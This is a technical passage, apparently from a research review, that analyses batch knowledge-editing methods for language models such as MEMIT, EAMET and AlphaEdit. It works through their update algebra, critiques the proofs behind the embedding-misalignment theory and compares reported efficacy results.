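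After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, specificity was 28.2% with MEMIT, 31.0% with AlphaEdit and 74.2% with SUIT. Efficacy was 99.7% with SUIT and 97.3% with AlphaEdit. SUIT's new key and its new way of computing the change both contributed to these gains, and either one alone gave a better overall score than AlphaEdit.

SUIT mainly addresses the upper bound, by keeping edits away from other subjects. It does little to bring different names for one subject together. On Llama-3-8B, its generalization was 90.3%, against 88.7% for AlphaEdit, and on GPT-J it was marginally lower than AlphaEdit's. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, so these scores don't test different names. Removing more of the shared part raised specificity, but past a certain point efficacy and generalization fell, because the edit also depends on some of those directions.

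Specificity tests on named neighbors may also miss some spillover. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the input vectors of a prompt and compared the final internal state before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit reduced the similarity of the two states to 67.7 on a scale where 100 means no change. It is unclear how much of this change is an error, because a slightly noisy "Slovenia" may still mean Slovenia, in which case the edit should affect it.

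### How unedited facts behave

These failures would be stronger evidence against editing if unedited facts each had one stable location inside a model. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. For each fact, they took several wordings and separately identified each wording's knowledge neurons, which are single entries of the activation vector k that contribute strongly to the right answer. They then divided the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for at least one. A low ratio means that different wordings rely on different neurons.

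Changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" hardly affected the neurons found for one fact about Suleiman I, but replaced most of them for a fact about the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus. With a fixed threshold for the consistency score, 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B were classed as inconsistent under all three methods of finding neurons, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but scores were low even for consistent facts, averaging less than 0.2 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 0.03 for inconsistent ones.

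Inconsistent facts were also harder to change. In Llama-3-8B, erasing the neurons found for one wording carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but roughly doubled perplexity.

The 77% figure is not a direct baseline for ROME's keys. Chen and colleagues reworded the relation and searched all layers for neurons that affect the answer, whereas Yan and colleagues renamed the subject and compared whole keys in one layer. A fact could depend on scattered neurons and still produce a consistent key at the end of the subject's name.

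The study shows that dependence on wording is normal in these models, so it should not be blamed on editing. A ROME edit cannot have caused the variation in its keys, because the layer computes k before multiplying by W, and ROME changes only W. "Republic of Slovenia" therefore produces the same key at that layer before and after the edit. The edit's weakness is that it relies on one key. An unedited model can reach "Europe" through different neurons for different wordings, probably because the fact appeared in many forms in its pretraining data. An edit made at one key changes one of these routes and may leave the others leading to the old answer.

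A success rate of 61% on rephrased subjects is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the unedited model gave the original answer, "Europe", for the same rephrasings. If it did so for only 70% of the names for Slovenia, most of the shortfall would be due to the model's failure to recognize the other names, whereas a rate near 100% would mean that the shortfall was due to the edit.

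## Why similar keys need similar residuals when many facts are edited together

A single edit weakens when a prompt's key differs from k∗. In a large batch, an edit can weaken even when the key matches k∗ exactly, because all the facts share one update. EAMET (Dai et al., ICLR 2026) attributes the failures of large batches to embedding misalignment, the conflict between facts that have similar keys but dissimilar residual embeddings.

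The misalignment score measures the mismatch for one fact. For fact i, the list P_k contains the cosine between its key and the key of every other fact in the batch, and P_r contains the same cosines for the residual embeddings. The score is the KL divergence between the two lists:

A(i) = KL(P_r ‖ P_k)

Suppose the key for Slovenia is close to the key for Slovakia and far from the key for Japan. The score is then low if the change intended for Slovenia resembles the one for Slovakia more than the one for Japan.

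The formula for the joint update lets us check this idea. The worked numbers and the checks of the theorem below are original to this report.

### How the facts in a batch share one update

MEMIT's update satisfies Δ(C_p + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ. The right-hand side is the sum of r_j k_jᵀ over all facts j, where r_j is the residual embedding of fact j. Solving for Δ and applying it to the key of fact i gives

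Δk_i = Σ_j β_ij r_j,  β_ij = k_jᵀ(C_p + KKᵀ)⁻¹k_i

Fact i therefore receives a mixture of all the residual embeddings in the batch. The coefficient β_ii is the share of its own residual embedding that it gets, and β_ij is the share of fact j's that comes with it. Its reconstruction error is

Δk_i − r_i = (β_ii − 1)r_i + Σ_{j≠i} β_ij r_j

The coefficients depend only on the keys and C_p. If G is the matrix of whitened similarities, with entries k_iᵀC_p⁻¹k_j, then the matrix of coefficients is G(I + G)⁻¹. For a batch of one, this reduces to a/(1 + a), the share that MEMIT delivers to a fact edited alone. If the whitened similarity is zero for every pair of different facts, each fact gets what it would get alone. Otherwise, the damage depends on how the facts' residual embeddings compare.

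### Two facts with keys of cosine 0.9

Take two keys of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and let C_p be 0.5 times the identity matrix. The calculation is easiest with the sum and the difference of the keys, because KKᵀ multiplies k₁ + k₂ by 1.9 and k₁ − k₂ by 0.1. The update therefore gives

Δ(k₁ + k₂) = 1.9/(0.5 + 1.9) × (r₁ + r₂) = 0.79(r₁ + r₂)

Δ(k₁ − k₂) = 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) × (r₁ − r₂) = 0.17(r₁ − r₂)

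Adding the two lines and halving the result gives Δk₁ = 0.48r₁ + 0.31r₂, which is what the first fact receives. The table applies this to residual embeddings of equal length and gives the error as a fraction of that length.

| Keys | Residual embeddings | Change that fact 1 receives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Any | 0.67 r₁ | 0.33 |
| Cosine 0.9 | Identical | 0.79 r₁ | 0.21 |
| Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.9 | 0.48 r₁ + 0.31 r₂ | 0.28 |
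| Cosine 0.9 | Orthogonal | 0.48 r₁ + 0.31 r₂ | 0.61 |
| Cosine 0.9 | Opposite | 0.17 r₁ | 0.83 |

If edits relocate both Slovenia and Slovakia to Antarctica and require the same change, each edit reinforces the other, and both countries retain more of their intended change than they would with orthogonal keys. If the edits require opposite changes, each cancels most of the other. If their residual embeddings are orthogonal, Slovenia gets about half of its own change plus almost a third of Slovakia's, which may push the model toward giving Slovakia's new continent for Slovenia.

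### The update as a ridge regression

MEMIT's formula is the solution of a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a linear function to data while penalizing large coefficients. The keys are the inputs, the residual embeddings are the targets, and Δ minimizes

Σ_i ‖Δk_i − r_i‖² + λ × (average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary text)

The penalty applies to changes in the layer's outputs for ordinary text, so it is largest for directions that many ordinary keys share.

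Ridge regression fits targets well when they vary smoothly with the inputs. A ridge model of house prices can fit two almost identical houses if they sold for similar amounts. If one sold for twice as much as the other, the model would need a very large coefficient on the small difference between them to fit both prices. The penalty discourages large coefficients, so the model predicts something near the average of the two prices for both houses.

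The eigenvectors of G define "smoothly" precisely for a batch of edits. Each eigenvector assigns a weight to each fact, and the update keeps a fraction g/(1 + g) of the component of R along it, where g is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors that give similar keys similar weights have large eigenvalues, so the update keeps more of those components. In the two-fact example, the update keeps 79% of the component that weights both facts equally (g = 3.8) and 17% of the component that gives them opposite weights (g = 0.2).

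To deliver both changes in full, Δ has to turn k₁ − k₂, which has length 0.45, into r₁ − r₂. If r₁ and r₂ are opposite vectors of length 1, their difference has length 2, so Δ must stretch its input by a factor of 4.5. If they are identical, a factor of 1.03 is enough. The penalty prevents large stretches, which would also magnify whatever part of an ordinary key lies in the stretched directions.

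### The same two facts edited one after the other

ROME makes its edits one at a time and delivers each in full, so the conflict takes another form. Hu and colleagues worked out how far later edits shift the output for an earlier fact j:

Σ_{i>j} p(k_i, k_j) × δ_i

Here p is the retrieval fraction between the two keys, and δ_i is the residual embedding of edit i, computed from the weights just before that edit. The last edit is exact, and the earliest ones accumulate the most interference. Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing requires the keys to be orthogonal after whitening.

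When the two facts in the example are edited in sequence, the first edit gives fact 1 the full r₁ but also adds an unwanted 0.9r₁ to fact 2. The second edit therefore has to add r₂ − 0.9r₁ to fact 2. Nine tenths of this also reaches fact 1, leaving it with 0.19r₁ + 0.9r₂. If the residual embeddings are identical, this is 1.09r₁, and the first edit survives almost unchanged. If they are opposite, it is −0.71r₁, and the second edit has reversed the first. Orthogonal keys therefore guarantee that a later edit does no harm, but they are not necessary. In both joint and sequential editing, the overlap between the keys determines how much the edits interfere, and the residual embeddings determine whether that interference does harm. Joint editing spreads the loss over both facts, while sequential editing puts all of it on the earlier one.

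### Theorem 1 and its two versions

In *NAMET*, the first version of the EAMET paper, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) presented the theory in a different form. They blamed "embedding collisions", meaning that the facts in a batch are too similar. Their Theorem 1 splits the reconstruction error into two parts.

The proof begins by defining S_i = k_i k_iᵀ and T_i = r_i k_iᵀ for each fact, with S and T as their sums over the batch. It requires the update to leave preserved knowledge completely unchanged, ΔC_p = 0, which reduces MEMIT's equation to ΔS = T. The smallest matrix that solves this is Δ = TS⁺. Here S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, which inverts S in the directions that the keys span and is zero in all others. Applying Δ to S_i and subtracting the target T_i gives the theorem:

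RL_i = (T_i S⁺S_i − T_i) + Σ_{j≠i} T_j S⁺S_i

The term in parentheses measures how well fact i reproduces its own target, and the sum is the interference from the other facts. Since T_j S⁺S_i equals (k_jᵀS⁺k_i) r_j k_iᵀ, the right-hand side is (Δk_i − r_i)k_iᵀ. So the theorem is the same β_ij expansion, with S⁺ in place of (C_p + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

This algebra is correct. The paper then argues that the error grows when the T matrices of different facts are similar, but its proof of this is flawed. The proof writes T_i as its own component plus multiples γ_ij of the other facts' T_j, and finds that the overlap raises the weight of each T_j in the result from 1 to 1 + γ_ij. But the target T_i also contains γ_ij T_j, so some of this increase belongs in the result, and the proof does not subtract it.

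In the two-fact example, the cosine between T₁ and T₂ is the cosine of the keys times the cosine of the residual embeddings. It is 0.9 when the residual embeddings are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. The error is 0.21 with identical residual embeddings and 0.61 with orthogonal ones, whereas the collision theory predicts a larger error for the identical ones.

NAMET recommended making residual embeddings more isolated from one another, whereas EAMET recommends making them as similar to one another as the keys are. The editing results do not show which theory is right. For LLaMA2-7B after 10,000 CounterFact edits, Dai and colleagues report 89.09% efficacy and 61.21% generalization for both methods.

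The new Theorem 1 ties a fact's reconstruction error to its misalignment score. Its proof also starts from Δk_i = Σ_j β_ij r_j and separates the fact's own term, β_ii r_i, from the other facts' terms. The proof treats β_ii = 0 as the ideal case, in which the weighted sum of the other residual embeddings equals r_i. This is possible only if residual embeddings resemble one another in the way the keys do, which is why the bound depends on misalignment.

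This choice of ideal case causes a contradiction. Any positive β_ii counts as a departure from the ideal, so the bound rises with β_ii. According to the paper's second corollary, however, failures come from a falling β_ii. The case of a single edited fact supports the corollary, because the error is 1 − β_ii and a larger coefficient reduces it.

The exact condition for zero error is

Σ_{j≠i} β_ij r_j = (1 − β_ii) r_i

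Any part of the intended change that a fact does not supply itself must come from the other facts, so β_ii alone is a poor measure of the error. If m facts have the same key and a = kᵀC_p⁻¹k = 2, every coefficient is 2/(1 + 2m), which is 0.67 for one fact and 0.18 for five. If all five facts have the same residual embedding, their contributions add up, and each fact receives 91% of the intended change. If the five residual embeddings point in unrelated directions, each fact receives 18% of its own change and 18% of each of the others. Only the second set of edits is likely to fail, although β_ii is the same in both cases.

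### Without the preservation term, misalignment does no harm

Both versions of the theorem leave out C_p, which matters more than the errors in the proofs. A matrix can map linearly independent inputs to any outputs. So if the keys in a batch are linearly independent and nothing penalizes the size of Δ, the least-squares solution satisfies Δk_i = r_i for every fact. In the NAMET formula, k_jᵀS⁺k_i is then 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so both parts of the error are zero. This holds no matter how similar the keys are or how badly the residual embeddings match them.

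The keys of LLaMA2-7B have 11,008 dimensions, and the main experiments edited 10,000 facts. CounterFact gives each fact its own subject, so its keys can all be linearly independent. ZsRE often has several facts about one subject, and these share a key. The NAMET proof assumes at one point that S has full rank, which requires at least 11,008 linearly independent keys, more than any of the LLaMA2-7B experiments used.

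Requiring ΔC_p = 0 also fails to remove C_p from the problem. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* points out that C_p is invertible once the preserved keys include as many independent keys as a key has dimensions, which is always the case in practice. The only update with ΔC_p = 0 is then Δ = 0, which edits nothing. MEMIT's updates never satisfy ΔC_p = 0. The method trades changes to ordinary text against errors on the new facts, so misalignment must have its effect through this trade-off or through a later step.

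The trade-off is large enough to matter. For a key drawn from ordinary text, kᵀC_p⁻¹k is on average the number of dimensions divided by λ. Dai and colleagues used λ = 4,000 for EAMET on LLaMA2-7B, where keys have 11,008 dimensions, so the average is about 2.8. A fact edited alone at such a key keeps 73% of its intended change in one layer. The two-fact example set kᵀC_p⁻¹k to 2, so its percentages are realistic if subject keys resemble ordinary ones.

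A large batch adds some loss even when no two keys are close. If the edited keys were random draws from the distribution of ordinary keys, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory would give the average β_ii. With λ = 4,000, that average would be 73% for one fact, 72% in a batch of 1,000 and 57% in a batch of 10,000. Unrelated keys should therefore add almost no loss at 1,000 facts. Yet in a comparison by Dai and colleagues, MEMIT's efficacy on LLaMA2-7B fell from 96.2% with 100 CounterFact edits to 50.0% with 1,000. Either the keys of real subjects form tight clusters, as the misalignment theory requires, or much of the decline has a cause other than reconstruction error.

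The number of dimensions does not act as a sharp limit either. LLaMA3-8B's keys have 14,336 dimensions, so 15,000 keys cannot all be linearly independent. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 CounterFact edits lowered MEMIT's efficacy on this model from 93.8% to 87.6%. Efficacy fell further on Qwen2.5-7B, from 90.1% to 77.5%, even though its keys have 18,944 dimensions, enough for 15,000 linearly independent keys.

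### A method meant to remove the reconstruction error

EMMET, the batch version of ROME, should provide a direct test, because its update has to satisfy Δk_i = r_i for every fact:

Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

where C is the matrix of preserved keys. If reconstruction error were what limits MEMIT, EMMET should do better. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B in batches of up to 10,000 facts and found almost identical performance. Editing a single layer, MEMIT was slightly better on Llama-2-7B, and with several layers EMMET was. The two methods also damaged Llama-2-7B's performance on other language tasks to a similar degree. The paper's explanation is that the averaged key only approximates the key of a real prompt, so exact reconstruction at that point is of little value.

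But the EMMET of these experiments does not reconstruct exactly. The matrix KᵀC⁻¹K contains the whitened similarities of the edited facts, and it was often ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue was many times its smallest. Inverting such a matrix magnifies rounding errors. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers added 0.1 times the identity matrix before inverting. With this addition the formula becomes

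Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K + 0.1·I)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹ = RKᵀ(0.1·C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The right-hand side is MEMIT's update with a tenth of the preservation weight. The two methods therefore differ only in the value of λ, and they should reach the same best performance, with EMMET needing a weight ten times as large. When the paper compared different weights, both methods did reach the same peak, and EMMET needed the larger weight. The paper attributes this to EMMET's stricter condition.

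The experiment therefore leaves open whether exact reconstruction would help. It also used the looser success criterion, which an edit can meet with much less than its full change. The poor conditioning means that some combinations of edited keys nearly cancel, and mismatched residual embeddings lose the most in those combinations.

### Errors from spreading an edit over several layers

Because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, later layers can make up for some of the reconstruction error in earlier ones. Suppose that in each of GPT-J's six edited layers, the keys are as similar to each other as in the two-fact example, and that the layers' changes add up without distortion. Two facts with identical residual embeddings then get 95% of the intended change, compared with 79% from one layer. Two facts with opposite embeddings get 35% instead of 17%, so most of the loss remains even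 when the edit is spread over six layers.

Spreading also introduces an error of its own, which would remain even if every layer reconstructed its targets perfectly. The fractions written into earlier layers all come from a vector found for the last edited layer, L, and an earlier layer might need a different vector to produce the same answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, compared the resulting update Δˡ for an earlier layer l with the update Δˡ* that a residual computed for that layer would give. They derived the bound

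‖Δˡ* − Δˡ‖ ≤ (‖Rˡ* − Rᴸ‖ + (L − l)‖Rᴸ‖) × ‖Q‖

where Q = Kᵀ(C_p + KKᵀ)⁻¹. They found that ‖Rˡ* − Rᴸ‖ increases with the distance from the last layer, and they expect the norms of R and Q to grow with the batch. As they acknowledge, a rising upper bound does not prove that the error itself rises. The term (L − l)‖Rᴸ‖ is also larger than it needs to be. Layer l gets Rᴸ/(L − l + 1), which can never differ from Rᴸ by more than the length of Rᴸ itself.

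Their experiments tested this more directly by adding the vector assigned to one layer straight to that layer's output, which removes the effects of keys and reconstruction error. Across 200 CounterFact facts in Llama3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the vector for the last edited layer raised the probability of the new answer by nearly 1.0. The vectors for the other layers raised it by less than 0.7, and those for the first layer by less than 0.1. Some of this difference is expected, because the first of five layers gets only a fifth of the change and isn't meant to produce the answer alone. But the vectors made by spreading the change across layers also pointed in increasingly different directions from vectors computed separately for each layer, which their length doesn't explain.

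Li and colleagues then edited only the first and last of the chosen layers and computed a separate residual for each. Performance improved by an average of 35.59% across 12 sequential batch-editing experiments. Nothing in this change makes the residual embeddings more similar for facts with similar keys, so some failures with large batches probably come from the spreading step rather than from misalignment.

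An experiment with EAMET shows why the two causes are hard to separate. On LLaMA2-7B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, EAMET reached 89.1% efficacy when it edited layers 3 and 4, and 77.6% when it edited layers 4 to 8. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the keys, whose average similarity at layer 8 is nearly twice that at layer 4. But editing layers 4 to 8 also spreads each change over five layers instead of two, so Li and colleagues' account predicts the same result.

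### What the misalignment score measures

Dai and colleagues' algorithm computes the score by putting cosines directly into a KL divergence, and gives no step that turns them into probabilities. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, whose entries cannot be negative and add up to 1, but cosines can be negative and have no fixed sum. As a result, the score can be lower for a mismatch than for a perfect match. With a single other fact whose key has cosine 0.9, a residual cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, while a residual cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29. A negative residual cosine has no score, because the logarithm is undefined.

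Normalizing the cosines, for example with softmax, makes the score valid but discards how large the cosines are overall. In the two-fact example, each list has one entry, which normalization always turns into 1. The score is then zero in every row of the table, although the error ranges from 0.21 to 0.83. In a larger batch, if all the keys have cosine 0.9 with one another and all the residual embeddings are orthogonal, both lists become uniform and the score is again zero, despite the severe conflict.

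The score also penalizes two different mismatches almost equally. Suppose the normalized weights for three other facts are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 based on keys, but a third each based on residual embeddings. One fact then has a similar key but no matching residual embedding, and the score is 0.51. If the two sets of weights are swapped, one fact has a similar residual embedding but no especially similar key, and the score is 0.46. When the keys of the two facts with similar residual embeddings are nearly orthogonal, this second mismatch does almost no harm, because β_ij is close to zero and the residual embedding of one fact barely affects the other.

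The more alike the residuals of similar keys are, the smaller the error ridge regression leaves, even past the point where their cosine matches that of the keys. When the keys have cosine 0.9, residual embeddings with cosine 0.9 leave an error of 0.28, and identical ones leave 0.21. But the residuals can't always be identical, since Slovenia and Slovakia need different changes if their new answers differ. Giving the residuals the same similarities as the keys is therefore a compromise between an easy fit and distinct answers.

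The intuition holds only for facts whose keys are close after whitening. If their residual embeddings are dissimilar, part of the intended change is lost, because delivering it in full would require large weights, which the preservation term penalizes. Facts with distant keys can have any residual embeddings. For one layer, the reconstruction errors of the whole batch are exactly the columns of −R(I + G)⁻¹, so no bound is needed. This formula predicts reconstruction error better than a comparison of raw cosines does, because it uses the whitened similarities, includes the preservation term and distinguishes harmful mismatches from harmless ones.

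## Tests of key and residual alignment

The misalignment theory is meant to explain why MEMIT's accuracy falls as a batch grows. Dai and colleagues edited batches of different sizes and summed the misalignment scores of the facts in each batch. On LLaMA2-7B, accuracy fell from 98.5% with 200 edits to 86.8% with 1,000, while the summed score rose from 79 to 554.

Because the score is summed over facts, it rises as facts are added even if each fact scores no worse. The score per fact rose from 0.40 to 0.55. If it had stayed at 0.40, the larger batch would still have summed to about 395, so roughly two thirds of the rise comes from adding facts. The score also does not predict accuracy across models. Deepseek-7B had a summed score of 562 with 1,000 edits, slightly above LLaMA2-7B's, but its accuracy was 97.8%.

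### Which facts in a batch fail

The first version of the paper, NAMET, avoided the problem of batch size by comparing facts within one batch. It gave each fact collision scores, which average the cosine similarity between that fact's vectors and those of the whole batch. On LLaMA2-7B, 132 of 1,000 facts failed. Of these, 73% were in the upper half for collisions between keys, and 70% were in the upper half for collisions between pairs of key and residual embedding. Chance would put 50% in each upper half, so failure is moderately associated with both kinds of collision.

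NAMET emphasized a higher figure, 95%, which is the share of failures with at least one of three collision scores in the upper half. Three unrelated scores would give 87.5% by chance. The corresponding figure for Deepseek-7B with 200 edits is 100%, but it is based on a single failed fact.

The published version reports the same accuracies but relates them to misalignment rather than collisions, so the same failures have served as evidence for both theories.

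### Prefixes and the most misaligned facts

Adding text before the prompt lowered accuracy further. With 200 edits on LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was 98.5% without a prefix, 84.2% with a 5-token prefix and 77.4% with a 50-token prefix. On Deepseek-7B, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4% with 5 tokens but was 85.1% with 50, so the presence of a prefix mattered more than its length.

Misalignment could plausibly cause this. A prefix shifts the key by a small vector ε, and the edited layer adds an extra Δε to its output. If similar keys need dissimilar changes, Δ has to turn a small difference between keys into a large difference in output, so the same ε disturbs the output more.

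The batch-size results fit this explanation. With 1,000 edits, LLaMA2-7B scored 86.8% without prefixes but only 50.0% in a separate test with five-token prefixes. If the two tests used the same settings, a short prefix lowered the score by about 14 points in a batch of 200 and 37 points in a batch of 1,000. Much of MEMIT's decline in large batches would then appear only when the key differs from the edited one, so reconstruction error at the edited key would not reflect it.

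Dai and colleagues also compared the 10 most misaligned facts with the 10 least misaligned and concluded that misalignment makes edits fragile. These samples are so small that one fact that always fails lowers its group's accuracy by 10 points. NAMET had made the same comparison with collision scores. After 50-token prefixes on LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was 28% for the 10 facts with the highest key collisions and 54% for the 10 with the lowest. But the average for all 200 facts was 77.4%, so the facts with the most isolated keys also did worse than average. Either the relationship is not simple, or 10 facts are too few to show it.

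### How EAMET aligns the residual embeddings

The model fixes the keys, so EAMET changes the residual embeddings. It first computes the keys of all the facts and the cosine between every pair. It then searches for the residual embeddings one fact at a time, holding those it has already found fixed. For fact i, it minimizes

−log P(new answer) + λ_KL × KL(P_r ‖ P_k) + λ_MSE × (1/M) Σ_j (cos(r_i, r_j) − cos(k_i, k_j))²

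The first term is an average over random prefixes, as in MEMIT. The second is the misalignment score, calculated only over earlier facts. The third term sums over the M = 50 earlier facts whose keys are most similar to that of fact i. The KL term compares the overall pattern of similarities, while the third term matches individual cosines for the closest neighbors, where a mismatch does the most harm. After the search, EAMET updates the weights with MEMIT's formula.

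The order of the facts made little difference, even though the first fact in the sequence has nothing to align with and the last has thousands of neighbors. On LLaMA2-7B, three random orders of 10,000 CounterFact facts gave 88.2% to 89.1% efficacy, compared with 89.1% for the original order. On ZsRE, shuffling lowered efficacy from 89.5% to about 87%, perhaps because it separates facts about the same subject. The alignment terms add about 0.03 seconds to a search that takes 5.6 seconds.

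### Results with 10,000 edits

EAMET had an efficacy of 89.1% to 93.9% on CounterFact across six models, and 85.7% to 92.4% on ZsRE. It beat the second-best method by an average of 8.0 points on CounterFact and 14.5 on ZsRE. With 15,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 83.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, 89.6% on Falcon-7B and 91.2% on LLaMA3-8B, 4 to 6 points above MEMIT.

Portability improved much less. On the 1,266 facts of Wiki-recent, Deepseek-7B's efficacy was 33.7% with MEMIT and 97.2% with EAMET, but its portability rose only from 52.3% to 56.4%. The portability prompts are also a weak test of whether a model has learned the fact. MEND, which trains a small network to produce edits, inserted none of the facts into Qwen2.5-7B and still scored 42.6% on portability.

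Dai and colleagues published misalignment scores for four of the models, so the scores can be compared with efficacy. Each cell of the table gives the summed score for 10,000 facts, followed by efficacy.

| Model | Dataset | MEMIT | PMET | EAMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | CounterFact | 11,506; 25.0% | 11,475; 74.2% | 377; 89.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | ZsRE | 22,245; 76.6% | 11,477; 77.3% | 165; 89.5% |
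| Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 18,498; 90.1% | 18,471; 65.7% | 374; 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ZsRE | 23,699; 54.1% | 18,463; 53.6% | 180; 91.0% |
| Deepseek-7B | CounterFact | 12,135; 62.1% | 12,155; 74.5% | 520; 89.7% |
| Deepseek-7B | ZsRE | 23,241; 57.1% | 12,046; 77.0% | 161; 87.3% |
| Falcon-7B | CounterFact | 8,564; 89.2% | 8,602; 77.6% | 385; 92.4% |
| Falcon-7B | ZsRE | 17,589; 82.9% | 8,590; 69.7% | 181; 92.4% |

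In every row, EAMET lowers the misalignment score, as its loss function requires, and has the highest efficacy. The results for MEMIT and PMET show that the score predicts efficacy poorly. The two methods have almost the same misalignment on LLaMA2-7B and CounterFact, yet PMET's efficacy is 49 points higher. On Falcon-7B and ZsRE, PMET has half MEMIT's misalignment, but its efficacy is 13 points lower. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B has the highest misalignment of the four models and also the highest efficacy.

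Lowering the misalignment score did not always help much. On Qwen2.5-7B, EAMET removed about 98% of the misalignment on CounterFact and gained 0.4 points over MEMIT, while on ZsRE it removed about 99% and gained 37 points. An edited fact can therefore be badly misaligned by this measure and still succeed, and facts with similar scores can fail at very different rates.

### The preservation weight may explain the pattern

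Dai and colleagues set EAMET's λ, the weight that protects existing knowledge, to 4,000 for LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Deepseek-7B, 1,000 for Falcon-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and 500 for Qwen2.5-7B. On CounterFact, EAMET's gain over MEMIT was 28 to 64 points on the three models with a λ of 4,000 and 0.1 to 3.2 points on the other three.

If the MEMIT runs used the same weights, the ridge-regression account predicts this result, because misalignment does harm through the preservation term. With λ at 500, a fact edited alone at an average key in Qwen2.5-7B keeps 97% of its intended change in one layer, so alignment has little to correct. The figure for LLaMA2-7B, with λ at 4,000, is 73%. The models do not differ in this way on ZsRE, probably because many of its facts share a subject and therefore a key, and no choice of λ can separate identical keys.

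On this reading, a lower λ might have given MEMIT much of EAMET's advantage on LLaMA2-7B, while preserving other knowledge somewhat less well. Running MEMIT at several values of λ would show whether this is true.

Dai and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each one separates its keys, but their measurements contradict this. The average cosine between CounterFact keys was 0.02 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.03 in Deepseek-7B, 0.05 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.19 in Falcon-7B. They describe Falcon-7B's keys as much more isolated, although these keys are the most similar of the four. MEMIT reached 89.2% on that model. One possible reason is that all of Falcon-7B's keys share a large component that raises their raw cosines but would be reduced by whitening.

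### Which part of EAMET produces the gain

Removing either of the two alignment terms lowered efficacy only slightly. On LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact efficacy fell by about 6 points without the KL term and 2 without the other term. On ZsRE, it fell by about 1 and 3 points, respectively. Dai and colleagues connect this difference to the data, saying that CounterFact's subjects are all different, so the overall pattern of similarities matters most, whereas ZsRE has many close neighbors whose cosines need matching individually.

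With either term alone, EAMET's CounterFact efficacy stayed above 80%, far above MEMIT's 25%. EAMET also starts each search from the subject's own residual stream, which gives similar subjects similar starting points. No run removed both terms, so it is hard to say how much the alignment losses contribute beyond this change in starting point. NAMET, which has no alignment loss, matched EAMET's efficacy just by moving padding tokens to the front of the prompt during the search.

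EAMET's results also depend on which layers it edits. When it edited layers 4 to 8, the common choice in earlier work, instead of layers 3 and 4, its efficacy on CounterFact was only 3 points above PMET's. Its generalization fell from 61.2% to 36.8%, below the 46.5% reported for PMET. If PMET used the common layers, much of EAMET's lead over it on LLaMA2-7B comes from the choice of layers.

### Twin cities and AlphaEdit

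According to the theory, gains should be largest where keys are most alike. This seems to be the case for CounterFact's twin-city relation, whose prompts usually have the form "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", so the same words precede each subject and make the keys similar. On LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT's efficacy and generalization on this relation were close to zero, while EAMET had about twice PMET's efficacy and four times its generalization. This is the paper's most direct support for the theory, although it comes from one relation in one model.

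In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced AlphaEdit's search for target vectors, which is much like MEMIT's, with the one EAMET uses. They left the rest of AlphaEdit unchanged and called the result AlphaEdit-Aligned. They then inserted 2,000 facts into LLaMA2-7B in a series of batches.

| Dataset | Batch size | Efficacy of AlphaEdit | Efficacy of AlphaEdit-Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 100 | 49.1% | 96.8% |
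| CounterFact | 500 | 39.1% | 96.4% |
| ZsRE | 100 | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| ZsRE | 500 | 94.5% | 95.5% |

Since the update formula stayed the same, the target vectors must have caused the improvement on CounterFact. But the theory predicts a larger gain on ZsRE, where similar keys are more common, and alignment added almost nothing there. On CounterFact with batches of 100, plain AlphaEdit had a fluency score of 332, compared with 506 for the aligned version. Low fluency indicates repetitive text, so AlphaEdit had probably damaged the model in general. The new targets may have prevented that damage through their length or direction, whether or not they matched the keys.

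### A second group's test of EAMET

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, used EAMET as a baseline for their method, Sparse Target Optimization (STO). They tested both on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each method inserting all its facts in one batch. They counted an edit as accurate only if the model generated exactly the new answer.

| Model | Dataset | Edits | MEMIT | EAMET | STO |
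|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 2,000 | 75.0% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | ZsRE | 2,000 | 61.2% | 60.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 2,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 2,000 | 96.6% | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | 2,000 | 92.3% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ZsRE | 2,000 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 10,000 | 47.6% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
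| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | 10,000 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 59.0% |

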